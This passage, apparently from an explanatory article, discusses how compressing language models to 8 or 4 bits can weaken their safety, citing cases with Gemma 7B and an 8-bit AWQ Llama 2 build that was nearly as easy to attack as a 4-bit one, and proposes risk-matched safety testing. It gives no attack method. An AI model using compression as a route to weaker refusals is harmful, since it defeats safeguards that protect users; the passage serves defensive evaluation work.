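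There are also exceptions at 8 bits. In the study of protected weights, Gemma 7B produced only invalid or irrelevant replies after compression with SmoothQuant, which rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits. Any quality check would catch that. *Q-resafe* reports a less obvious failure: an 8-bit AWQ build of Llama 2 was almost as easy to attack as the 4-bit build. Rounding to 8 bits introduces little error, so something else may have gone wrong, but users of that build would have faced the same risk whatever the cause.

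A sensible compromise is to match the amount of testing to the risk. An 8-bit build from a familiar tool might need only a few hundred requests that the original model barely refuses, and a check that the chat template works. A build at 4 bits or below, or one that someone has repaired, needs the full comparison. Kadadekar recommends running safety tests alongside quality tests instead of after them, so that nobody skips the safety tests because the quality score is good.

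Developers could make testing easier for everyone by publishing their test requests with the original model's reply to each one. A volunteer could then run only the compressed build, as long as the developer also named the software and settings used to produce those replies. The most dangerous requests would have to stay private, so the developer or a trusted tester would still need to run those.
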